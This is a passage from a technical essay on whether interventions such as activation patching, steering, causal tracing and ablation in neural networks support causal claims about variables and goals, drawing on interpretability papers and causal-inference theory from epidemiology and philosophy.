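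A researcher can easily close this gap in a network by running the same prompt with and without the edit, which a doctor can't do with a patient. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. I think the difficulty is greatest when the claim is about a concept. For example, researchers can't test whether a model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful until they know which activations amount to recognising harm. Whether the question has a definite answer also depends on how precisely they define the change.

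### A patch that takes an unusual route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that patching a direction can produce the right output by a route the network doesn't normally use. In their smallest example, the network has three hidden units, with activations (*x*, 0, *x*) for an input *x*. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals *x*. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but never changes, so they call it dormant. The third alone seems to determine the output.

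An input of 5 gives the activations (5, 0, 5), and an input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1). If we patch the third unit from the first input into the second, the activations become (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5, as expected. We can also patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores the third unit. The values along it are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds 4/√2 times the direction, or (2, 2, 0). The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 again. The patch has used the difference in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second one.

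Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, deny that this is an illusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They examine the test that Makelov and colleagues use to detect bad directions, which removes the part of a direction that can't affect the output and patches along the rest. If most of the effect disappears, the direction is suspect. Applied to the third unit, (0, 0, 1), the test leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the patch then gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the direction that was supposed to be genuine.

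That figure comes from using the remainder at its reduced length. If we rescale the remainder to length 1, the patch gives 5, but so does the remainder of the supposedly illusory direction. With or without rescaling, the test can't identify the good direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues say that the labels in the example are artificial. We can rotate the axes, without changing the network, so that (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries the input to the output and the other two axes contribute nothing. Calling the third unit the real route therefore assumes that single units are the real parts of the network.

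Their experiment on GPT-2 is harder to dismiss, because such a rotation would have to mix different components of the model. GPT-2 had to supply the last word of a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives some milk to someone. It normally gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", and patches from sentences with the names in the other order should shift the prediction towards "John". A shift of 100 percent would make the two names about equally likely on average. Patching the whole perceptron in one layer shifted the prediction by −8 percent, slightly away from "John". Yet patching a single direction that DAS found inside that perceptron shifted it by 46.7 percent, and the shift fell to 13.5 percent when Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part. Patching a learned direction in the residual stream after the same layer shifted the prediction by 140.7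 percent, and nearly all of that effect remained in the same test.

Wu and colleagues object that the perceptron patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they would call a failure to find anything. They have a point about measuring the shift in the model's preference, since a preference can shrink by half without any answer changing. But several components often contribute to one answer, so one that moves the preference halfway would matter if the effect were real. The two groups largely agree about where the variable is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the residual stream direction changed the answer in 70 percent of cases and the perceptron direction in 4 percent.

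Patching part of the perceptron had a larger effect than patching the whole, which should have raised suspicion. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that for small changes, the effects of patching parts at right angles to one another add up to the effect of patching everything. If one part gives +3 and the whole gives +1, the rest must give −2. The part's larger effect is therefore not evidence that it isolates the variable better, because in ordinary operation the rest of the state also changes and counteracts the part's effect.

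DAS tends to find such parts because its usual training rewards larger effects without limit. In one small language model reading film reviews, changing a learned direction in the final state moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective, so that the target was the effect of replacing the whole input. This brought the learned direction's effect close to that target across fourteen models. Patching the whole state involves no training, so it is a useful reference for any learned direction.

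To test how often patches work by the wrong route, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the planted pathways, which were of the more visible kinds, supplied most of the effect in 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes. Two common measures of how far patched activations are from natural ones did worse than chance on this task at identifying the successes that depended on a planted pathway.

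In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on units leaving their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of successful interventions on a grammar task depended on this when Liu and Chen kept DAS away from the directions likely to carry the real signal. So optimised patches will use a hidden pathway if there is one, but such pathways seem rare in some models. The check could miss pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

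### Finding a fact and editing it

Before making the Eiffel Tower edit, Meng and colleagues tried to find where a model stores facts. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. In the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which spoils the prediction. In the third, they keep the noise but restore the original activations at one layer and one token. The more the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the more those activations matter to the prediction.

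In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 statements. Restoring a single middle-layer state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points, and most of this effect came from the perceptrons. Meng and colleagues therefore rewrote facts by editing the weights of one middle-layer perceptron. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that these perceptrons store facts.

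In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will succeed for each fact. Across 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual place to edit, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers where editing worked well, yet editing those layers still changed them.

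This is consistent with causal tracing, which measures which states can restore an answer, whereas editing depends on where new information can reach the output. Someone could plant a false story in a newspaper at the reporter's desk, the editor's desk or the printing press, and success at any of them wouldn't show where the original story came from. Makelov and colleagues suggest a more specific explanation. A weight edit of this kind is roughly equivalent to patching one direction, so it can also work through a dormant pathway in a layer that never held the fact.

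Wang and Veitch (2025) give an even clearer warning in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They repeated a well-known experiment on Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads (the units that make up its attention modules). They used probes to find the 16 heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a "truthful" vector at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads usually had little effect. The difference was statistically significant (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), so truthfulness seemed to be localized in the heads the probes had selected.

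The researchers then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. At the 16 chosen heads, it worked about as well as retraining the model's attention outputs in every layer, and it often worked just as well at the random heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them were enough on their own, although none had a high probe score. The simple edits had worked better at the chosen heads partly because the researchers had used the same activations to choose the heads and construct the edits. If a strong enough edit works almost anywhere, its success shows that a place can influence the output, but not that it holds the variable.

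### States that no input produces

An edited network may also be in a state that it would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this can happen even when every copied value is natural. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). A patch that takes the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. The maze experiment combined eleven channels from one maze with 117 from another, so it could have produced such mismatches.

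Steering usually goes further. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, for realistic models, common steering vectors almost surely produce activations that no prompt could. Grant and colleagues cite published experiments that multiplied a feature's value by up to 15. They consider the unnatural part of such a change harmless to most claims if it lies in directions that don't affect later layers, but if it sets off a computation that never occurs naturally, the model may produce the expected output for the wrong reason.

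Steering activations in a straight line can distort a model's predictions even when the line runs between two natural states. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies a language model that infers the average of some numbers, and whose activations follow a curve as that average changes. It reports that steering in a straight line from an average of 300 towards 700 gave predictions at 500 that were far too spread out, while steering along the curve kept them close to the normal distribution the model should have predicted. A researcher who saw only the distorted predictions might have concluded that the model had no variable for the average, when the distortion came from steering in a straight line.

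### When an edit does nothing

In an example Mueller borrows from philosophy, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would have broken it. If we removed one rock at a time, we would conclude that neither mattered, as with the two interchangeable units in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. This is called overdetermination. In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock hits first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed.

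Language models have something like preemption. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. In GPT-2's task with Mary and John, three attention heads normally copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing all three reduces the model's margin in favour of the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. It proposes ablating every other component twice, once with the main heads present and once without them. Ablating the backups has a much larger effect in the second test.

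Information can also be spread across many parts of a network. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), ablating a single readable unit hardly changed the network's predictions, because many units carried the same feature. The paper recommends removing the feature's direction from all of them at once. Arghal and colleagues' grid experiment may be similar, since patching changed the moves only when it covered every layer.

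A later component can look like a backup for an earlier one when it isn't. Suppose a component adds 10 to the score of an answer, and a later component always subtracts 40 percent of whatever the first one adds. The net contribution is 6. Deleting the first component removes both the 10 and the subtraction of 4, so the score falls by only 6. The later component seems to have made up for 4 points of the loss, although it followed the same rule throughout. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that a single deletion can't distinguish this from a real backup. Halving the first component's output can distinguish them, because the later component's subtraction would shrink by 2 under the proportional rule, while a backup with a threshold might not respond at all.

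Removing a component's activity may change nothing even if the component is a cause, because another cause can be enough to produce the same result. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and either rock would break it, the bottle still breaks when one of them doesn't throw. Mueller therefore recommends adding activity to a component when it is inactive as well as removing it when it is active. He says that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated true overdetermination of this kind in a large language model, where causes usually add up and each makes some measurable difference. Even so, a null result from one kind of edit is weak evidence that a variable is absent.

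### What a convincing intervention includes

A good experiment compares the edit with random edits of the same size. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) does this for a vector meant to make Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT explain things by analogy. Random vectors of the same length left the model's score at about 3.22, and the analogy vector raised it to 3.94. But given Wang and Veitch's results, matching the size isn't enough if the researcher has optimised the edit, because the edits at random locations need to be optimised just as well.

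The effect should also grow with the dose and reverse when the vector is subtracted. Subtracting the analogy vector on prompts that normally elicit analogies lowered the rating of those analogies from 3.22 to 2.41. A direction in *Representation Without Control* (2026) that was supposed to control how much a model would bet failed this test, because steering in opposite directions didn't produce opposite changes. At one large negative dose, the average bet rose by 7.22 while the median change was zero. Very large doses can disrupt any pattern, so a reversal only at those doses means little. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), one response fell back at the highest dose, which the paper attributes to general degradation. It also cautions that failing to steer a model towards the truth doesn't rule out that the model uses a representation of truth.

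A claim about a variable also predicts the side effects of editing it. If an edit has really changed what a model takes the capital of Canada to be, related statements should change too. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) tested this for edits made with Meng and colleagues' method. The edits usually changed the target sentence, but did much worse when the test reversed the relation or used synonyms. We would expect this pattern if the edits changed only how the model completes one sentence. Before running such an experiment, researchers ought to write down what should change and what should stay the same.

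Researchers need to measure an edit's effect with something other than the tool they used to choose the edit. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) steered a vision-language model along a probe's direction for left and right, then used the same probe to measure the effect. The probe's reading moved the predicted way in 90 percent of cases, about 82 times as far as with a control vector of equal length. But the control was a direction that doesn't affect the probe's reading. The result shows that the change survives in the activations, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would answer questions about the scene differently.

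Researchers can better test what a variable represents by measuring several indicators instead of one. Suppose they think they have found a variable for a model's estimate of how harmful a request is. Raising it should make the model refuse more often, rate the request as more harmful when asked, and warn the user more strongly if it does answer. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's result implies that if a single variable is behind these indicators, changing it must move them in fixed proportions, at least for doses small enough that none of them has hit its ceiling. Researchers could then try a second edit, such as patching in activations from a more harmful request, and see whether the proportions stay the same. If steering raises refusals but doesn't change the harm ratings, they have probably found a way to make the model refuse without changing its estimate of harm.

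## What must be true for "the goal caused the action" to have a definite meaning?

Suppose a researcher adds a vector to the maze network's activations, and the network turns left instead of right. The experiment shows that adding the vector changed the move. Saying that the network's goal caused the turn also implies that the network would have moved differently if its goal, and nothing else, had been different. If the goal is a real variable, a researcher who measures or edits it badly will get the size of its effect wrong, and a better experiment could correct the error. But if "goal" is ill defined, the effect has no correct size for a better experiment to find.

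### Different in what way?

The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins set out the basic requirement in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024). Write *A* for the treatment a person received, *Y* for what happened to her, and $Y^a$ for what would have happened if she had received treatment *a*. Consistency is the condition that

$$Y^a = Y \quad \text{for everyone with } A = a$$

So if a woman took aspirin and died, then she would have died had she taken aspirin. This seemingly obvious claim only makes sense if *a* describes the treatment precisely enough for $Y^a$ to have a single value, and Hernán thinks that many causal questions don't describe the treatment that precisely.

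His best-known example is obesity. In 2008 he and Sarah Taubman asked what it means to say how long somebody would live with a body mass index of 20. As *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* explains, they argued that the effect on mortality may depend on how people lose the weight, for instance through exercise or liposuction, so a claim about obesity is too vague unless it names an intervention. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* mentions another ambiguity, that losing weight from the waist seems to have different consequences from losing it from the hips. Critics object that by this standard high blood pressure couldn't be a cause of anything either.

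Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that Hernán and Taubman confuse a state with the means of producing it. Nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of air in it, yet tyre pressure affects how bumpy the ride is. For Pearl, the effect of obesity is what would follow from a minimal change to the body's fat with everything else left alone, even if no doctor could make that change.

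This works for exercise and liposuction but not for waist fat and hip fat. Exercise and liposuction are two ways of reaching a state, and a careful study might separate their side effects from the effect of the fat. Waist fat and hip fat are different states that are both called obesity. Pearl partly concedes this when he says that obesity should ideally be a list of many factors. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, similarly distinguishes between studies that disagree because their interventions were imperfect and studies that disagree because the variable has no well-defined effect. Imperfect interventions alone are no reason to give up the variable.

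Researchers who experiment on networks avoid most of the other problems epidemiologists face. When nobody has assigned treatments at random, Hernán and Robins also require exchangeability, meaning that treated and untreated people would have fared equally well under the same treatment. In their heart transplant example, 69 percent of recipients were in critical condition, compared with 43 percent of the other patients, so comparing the two groups' outcomes directly would be misleading. They also require positivity, meaning that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment. A researcher who runs a network on the same input with and without an edit satisfies both conditions.

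The remaining condition is consistency. "Setting this activation to 5" is precise, but "giving the network a different goal" could mean giving it a different target square, a weaker tendency to move towards the same square or a different rule for choosing squares, and each might change its moves differently.

### Two variables under one name

Total cholesterol is the standard example of an ambiguous state. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, invent figures for a population in which LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it:

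| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Raising total cholesterol from low to medium can change the risk by +0.4, −0.3 or +0.05, depending on whether LDL or HDL rises and in whom. A diet that raises LDL takes the risk from 0.4 to 0.8, and one that raises HDL takes it from 0.4 to 0.1. A drug that raises LDL in half the patients and HDL in the other half gives an average risk of 0.45.

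Even a study of millions of people would only give a precise estimate of an average that depends on this population's mix of HDL and LDL. Here 20 percent of people have high HDL and 40 percent have high LDL, independently of each other. So 12 percent have a medium total because of HDL and 32 percent because of LDL, and the average risk among them is (0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8) / 0.44, or about 0.61. A new drug might not reproduce that mix. A randomised trial would also produce a number that looked definite, but Spirtes and Scheines warn that nothing in the trial would show how much the number depended on the way the treatment worked.

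A variable that mixes others can be well defined as a cause of one outcome but not of another. In a second set of figures, the risk of heart disease is 0.1 when total cholesterol is low, 0.3 when it is medium (however that total is made up) and 0.8 when it is high, so total cholesterol has a definite effect on heart disease. It has no definite effect on another disease in the example, because the risk of that disease depends only on HDL (0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is low).

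The same arithmetic applies to directions in a network. Suppose a researcher labels a direction in the maze network "goal strength", and its value *g* is really the sum of two components, *c* and *k*. The first pulls the network towards the cheese and the second pulls it towards the top right corner. During training the cheese was always near that corner, so the two might well have risen and fallen together, and one label would have fitted both. Now put the cheese somewhere else, and suppose that the network's preference for the cheese over the corner is

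$$s = 2c - k$$

A logistic function turns *s* into the probability that the network heads for the cheese. If *s* starts at 0, that probability is 50 percent. Raising *g* by 1 through *c* alone makes *s* equal to 2 and the probability 88 percent. Raising *g* by 1 through *k* alone makes *s* equal to −1 and the probability 27 percent. Steering along the direction raises *c* and *k* by 0.5 each, which makes *s* equal to 0.5 and the probability 62 percent.

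The steering result is exact and repeatable, and as a fact about that vector there is nothing wrong with it. As "the effect of the goal" it is no better than the other two. A researcher who patched in activations from another maze could get any figure in between, depending on how much of the increase in *g* came from *c*. (If both components pushed the network equally hard to leave its starting square, *g* would have a definite effect on that.)

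By contrast, errors in measuring a real variable can be corrected. If a researcher holds *k* constant and measures *c* with a probe whose reliability is 0.5, a regression of *s* on the probe's readings gives an effect of 1 instead of the true effect of 2. Doubling the estimate corrects it. No similar correction is possible for *g*, because its effect has no true value.

### Edits that change something else as well

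Even a well-defined variable needs an edit that leaves the other causes alone. The philosopher James Woodward has proposed three conditions for an ideal intervention on *X* when the question is how *X* affects *Y*. In Dong's summary, the intervention must:

1. set *X* by itself, so that the usual causes of *X* no longer make a difference;
2. affect *Y* only by way of *X*;
3. be statistically unrelated to anything that affects *Y* by another route.

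Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed if it breaks the second condition, like a thick finger that presses two keys at once. Suppose that losing ten kilograms lowers somebody's risk of death by 5 percentage points, and that exercise directly lowers it by a further 3 points and dieting by a further 1. A trial in which people lose that weight through exercise will show a drop of 8 points, and one in which they lose it through dieting will show a drop of 6. Both figures overestimate the effect of the weight loss, which is still 5 points. Anyone who knows the direct effect of exercise can subtract it. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* describes another solution, which is to compare treatments that reduce weight by different mechanisms. If they all improve health by similar amounts, the weight loss itself probably caused the improvement.

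The experiment on the maze network's cheese channels was fat-handed too, but it included a way to estimate the side effects. Patches changed the move in 40 percent of cases when the cheese's position differed between the two mazes, and in 11 percent when it didn't. The 29-point difference is a better estimate of the position's contribution than the full 40 percent, if the side effects were about the same in both cases.

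The other two conditions are less of a problem in networks. Steering violates the first because it adds to whatever value the earlier layers produced, but Dong points out that such "soft" interventions can still give reliable information about causes. Running the same input with and without the edit satisfies the third.

Woodward has revised the second condition so that an effect running through the parts that make up *X* doesn't count as bypassing *X*. The revision is meant to deal with the objection that every edit to a goal is fat-handed because a goal in a network consists of activations, and it is the activations that change the move.

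A harder case is a goal that nobody could change separately even in principle. The cheese channels might be both the network's record of where the cheese is and its target. If the same activations are both, no edit can change the target without changing the record. The combined state would have a definite effect on the moves, but the goal's own contribution would be undefined. The tyre's pressure, by contrast, is a distinct quantity even though nobody can change it alone.

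### When the goal is another name for the behaviour

Saying that a network went to the cheese because it had the goal of reaching cheese explains very little if "had the goal" means only that the network tends to go to cheese. Molière made fun of doctors who gave the same kind of explanation when they said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

In the 1950s and 1960s, philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein, such as A. I. Melden, used a similar idea to argue that desires and intentions don't cause actions at all. Their argument, known as the logical connection argument, starts from David Hume's principle that a cause and its effect must be distinct, so that one can conceive of either without the other. But we can't describe an intention to raise an arm without mentioning the raising of an arm, and a person who never did anything to get a drink, given every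 chance, would not count as wanting one. If wanting and acting are logically connected in this way, they aren't distinct, so one can't cause the other. On this view, "because she wanted to" helps us understand an action without identifying its cause.

Donald Davidson replied in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that causation holds between events, while logical connections hold between descriptions of them. If a spark caused a fire, "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is true but uninformative, and the spark still caused the fire. He also argued that it is hard to explain actions without causes. A man who wants both to hear music and to annoy his neighbour may turn up the volume only for the music. The natural explanation is that, although he had both reasons, only the first caused his action.

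Davidson's reply is convincing, but it works only for a goal that can also be described in another way. We can describe the spark by its temperature and position, without mentioning fire. A goal that is only a tendency to behave in a certain way has no second description, and Dong notes that the effect of *X* on *Y* is undefined when the two are logically related. If "has the goal of reaching cheese" means "goes to cheese whenever it can", nobody can give a network the goal and then test whether it goes to cheese, because going is part of having the goal. If it means that certain channels have certain values, researchers can set those values and see whether the network goes to the cheese, and it might not.

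The reasoning can also be circular in a less obvious way, if a researcher searches for the direction that best predicts where a network will go, calls it the goal, and then reports that the goal predicts where the network goes. To avoid this, the researcher has to test the direction on behaviour they didn't use to choose it.

Shkolnikov describes a case in which the supposed cause of an answer isn't there. A user asks a language model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and to reply only "DONE". Later the user asks what the number was, and the model answers "7". Suppose the user repeats the game many times, with random sampling only in the final reply. The answers can differ between runs, although the model was in exactly the same state in every run up to the last question. So no run can have contained a choice specific to that run before then, and saying that the model answered "7"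 because it had chosen 7 merely redescribes the answer.

### Are the variables a matter of judgement?

None of these conditions determines which variables to use. Dong observes that the standard theory of causal modelling assumes somebody has already chosen suitable variables and offers no procedure for checking that they are suitable.

One can argue broadly that every causal claim about a network rests on a person who looks at examples and agrees that the label fits the variable. Causal inference begins only after the variables are chosen, so it can neither supply nor validate them. Somebody has to decide that "truthfulness" is a variable and what it includes. "Helpfulness" and "helpfulness that creates no legal risk for the company" are different variables, and no theorem determines which to use. Sparse autoencoders only move the decision elsewhere, because people choose the training data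 and the constraints, and then judge the features by whether they make sense. Researchers can at most make this judgement reproducible by defining each variable in plain language, having people label samples according to the definition, and publishing the labelling procedure with the code.

The advice is good, but the argument overlooks that some variables predict the results of new interventions better than others, even though researchers use judgement to choose all of them. A researcher who uses only the direction *g*, and has seen only the steering experiment, will predict that *s* rises by 0.5 whenever *g* rises by 1. When one patch raises *g* by 1 through *c* alone and another does so through *k* alone, *s* changes by 2 and −1, so both predictions are wrong by 1.5. A researcher who uses *c* and *k* can estimate their effects from the two patches and correctly predict the steering result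 without having seen it, as 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5.

Prediction can't settle every choice, though. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, examines what happens when researchers describe the same system in different but equivalent variables. For example, one could replace *c* and *k* with their total, *t* = *c* + *k*, and their difference, *d* = *c* − *k*. The preference for the cheese is then

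$$s = 0.5t + 1.5d$$

which always gives the same answer as 2*c* − *k*. But an edit that raises only *c* now changes two variables, *t* and *d*. As Spirtes points out, whether an action counts as a manipulation of one variable depends on which others are in the set. Raising the total by 1 with the difference fixed increases *s* by 0.5. Raising it by 1 with *c* fixed means raising *k*, which lowers *s* by 1. "The effect of the total, other things being equal" has a definite value only once somebody has said what the other things are.

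Joshi and colleagues use the term equivalence class for a set of hypotheses that fit the available evidence equally well, and they want researchers to state the class instead of presenting one member as the truth. The class can shrink when new experiments become possible. Two iron filings, one of them magnetised, may look and weigh the same, but somebody with a magnet can tell them apart. Similarly, no one could have separated *c* from *k* using only mazes in which they rose together. However, no experiment will separate "*c* and *k*" from "total and difference", so the choice between those descriptions is a matter of convenience. People must also judge which outcomes matter and whether *c* should be called a desire for cheese.

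### Putting the assumptions in writing

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that studies that use causal language should list the assumptions behind it. For patching, they name three: the patched components account for every route to the behaviour, the patch doesn't activate a dormant route, and the chosen measure captures the behaviour of interest. For sparse autoencoders, their list includes the assumption that each feature stands for one concept. A feature that blends several concepts has the same problem as the cholesterol example.

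They criticize papers for reporting a good score instead of stating an assumption. For example, a large patching effect doesn't rule out a dormant route.

To find out how common this is, they examined ten papers, including some of the best known in the field. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None included a test that could have shown an assumption to be false, though three included partial checks. Five treated a good score as support for a causal claim without separating the two questions, and three more did so with caveats. Only two clearly separated the questions, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods. One was Makelov and colleagues' paper on patches that take an unusual route.

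In a second audit, two coders also found no section on identification assumptions in any of 30 papers. This is weak evidence because they saw only the abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper has such a section. The coders agreed only 57 percent of the time on how much a paper disclosed. Either 19 or 26 papers offered a score in place of an assumption, depending on the rule for resolving disagreements. The argument therefore depends mostly on the first ten papers, which Lin and Liu picked deliberately and a single person coded. Lin and Liu say that sample can't show how widespread the problem is.

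Lin and Liu want authors to state in a paper's abstract whether a claim is causal and what strategy supports it, and to number the assumptions in the main text. They also want authors to test each core assumption, show how the conclusions would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it. The proposal doesn't apply to researchers who make no causal claims. They recognise that such sections could turn into boilerplate, and they want reviewers to watch for that.

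A claim about goals must also define the cause without referring to the effect, which none of their lists requires. For the maze network, a researcher could define the goal as the position that the eleven channels encode, and state the assumption that nothing else in those channels affects the move. The 11 percent figure would then be evidence against that assumption, and readers would know that the 40 percent was probably too high.

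## Can a network be matched to any algorithm one likes?

A researcher who defines the maze network's goal as "the position that the eleven channels encode" has to choose a rule for translating activations into positions. If the rule can be as complicated as the researcher likes, the researcher can find almost any variable in almost any network, including networks that have learned nothing.

### Intervening and translating

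Causal abstraction is a precise account of what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm. It involves a high-level algorithm *H*, a low-level network *L*, a map *τ* that turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a second map *ω* that pairs interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm. A researcher can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. Or the researcher can translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if both procedures always give the same answer:

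$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here *i* is any of the permitted interventions.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Geiger, Harding and Icard, illustrates this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A simple algorithm has four binary inputs, A1 to A4. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal, B2 is 1 if A3 and A4 are equal, and the output C is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal.

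Suppose two units in a small network compute ReLU(A1 − A2) and ReLU(A2 − A1). Both are 0 if A1 and A2 match, and one is 1 if they differ. The map therefore sets B1 to 1 if the two units are equal and to 0 otherwise. Another two units do the same for B2, and later layers compare the pairs. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first two units hold (1, 0), so B1 is 0, B2 is 1 and C is 0. If a researcher overwrites those units with (0, 0), the network's answer changes to 1, and so does the algorithm's when B1 is set to 1. This is a constructive abstraction because each variable has its own separate set of units.

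If the values (0, 0) came from another input, such as (1, 1, 0, 1), this would be an interchange intervention, or swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the usual score for a match between a network and an algorithm:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer}}{\text{all swaps tried}}$$

For a yes-or-no task, guessing gets about 50 percent.

Trained networks rarely give each variable its own units, so distributed alignment search changes the coordinates first. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that the method rotates the activations from both inputs, swaps the coordinates assigned to the variable, and rotates back. Suppose the new axes are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the first one carries B1. The activations (2, 1) have the coordinates (2, −1), and the activations (1, 3) from another input have the coordinates (3, 1). Swapping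 the first coordinate gives (3, −1), and rotating back gives (2.6, 1.8). The rotation is the alignment map, and the search trains it to match the algorithm's answers. In a network trained on the equality task, researchers found no sets of units that matched B1 and B2, but they found both after rotating the activations.

### A circuit that may or may not contain B2

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for the same task. Its unit D1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal, just like B1. Its unit D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D2. No unit computes whether A3 and A4 are equal. But one can relabel the circuit's states by setting B1 to D1, and B2 to 1 whenever D1 and D2 are equal:

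| D1 | D2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The relabelling is one-to-one, so it loses no information, and it turns the second circuit into the first. Whether the second circuit contains B2 depends on which interventions are allowed.

Suppose researchers can only set one unit at a time to a fixed value. Changing B1 in the first circuit always changes the answer, but changing D1 in the second never does, because C depends only on D2. Setting D2 to 1 makes the answer 1 for every input, while setting B2 to 1 in the first circuit makes the answer equal to B1. By this standard, the second circuit has no B2, and it computes B1 but doesn't use it to produce the answer.

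If researchers can also replace the rule that sets a unit's value, they can reproduce every intervention on the first circuit. For example, to set B2 to 1, they make D2 a copy of D1. To set B1 to 1, they fix D1 at 1 and make D2 indicate whether A3 and A4 are equal. By this standard, B2 exists in the second circuit. But the researchers had to supply the comparison of A3 with A4, which the second circuit never makes separately.

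*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact match shows that two models agree under corresponding interventions, but not where the network represents each variable. A constructive abstraction does show this, because it assigns a block of the network to each variable. Of the four verdicts, "a pattern with no separable part" best fits B2 in the second circuit.

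The difference matters when the task changes. If a child who uses the first circuit learns to tell up arrows from down arrows, she can feed the arrows into B2 and leave the rest of the circuit unchanged. A child who uses the second circuit makes no separate judgement about the second pair, so she has none to reuse.

### Why any algorithm can be made to fit

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this kind of relabelling can go much further. If the alignment map can be any one-to-one function on each layer, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

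1. One can list the possible inputs one by one. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network does the task correctly.

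The interventions must also use values from runs on actual inputs, as interchange interventions do. The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in language models, but this seems to be rare.

The theorem holds because, by the second assumption, a layer's activations identify the input. If every possible input has a serial number, a map can therefore translate the activations into coordinates that each contain the whole number. Each variable of the algorithm has its own coordinate, and one can read the variable's value by looking up the value it takes for the input with that number.

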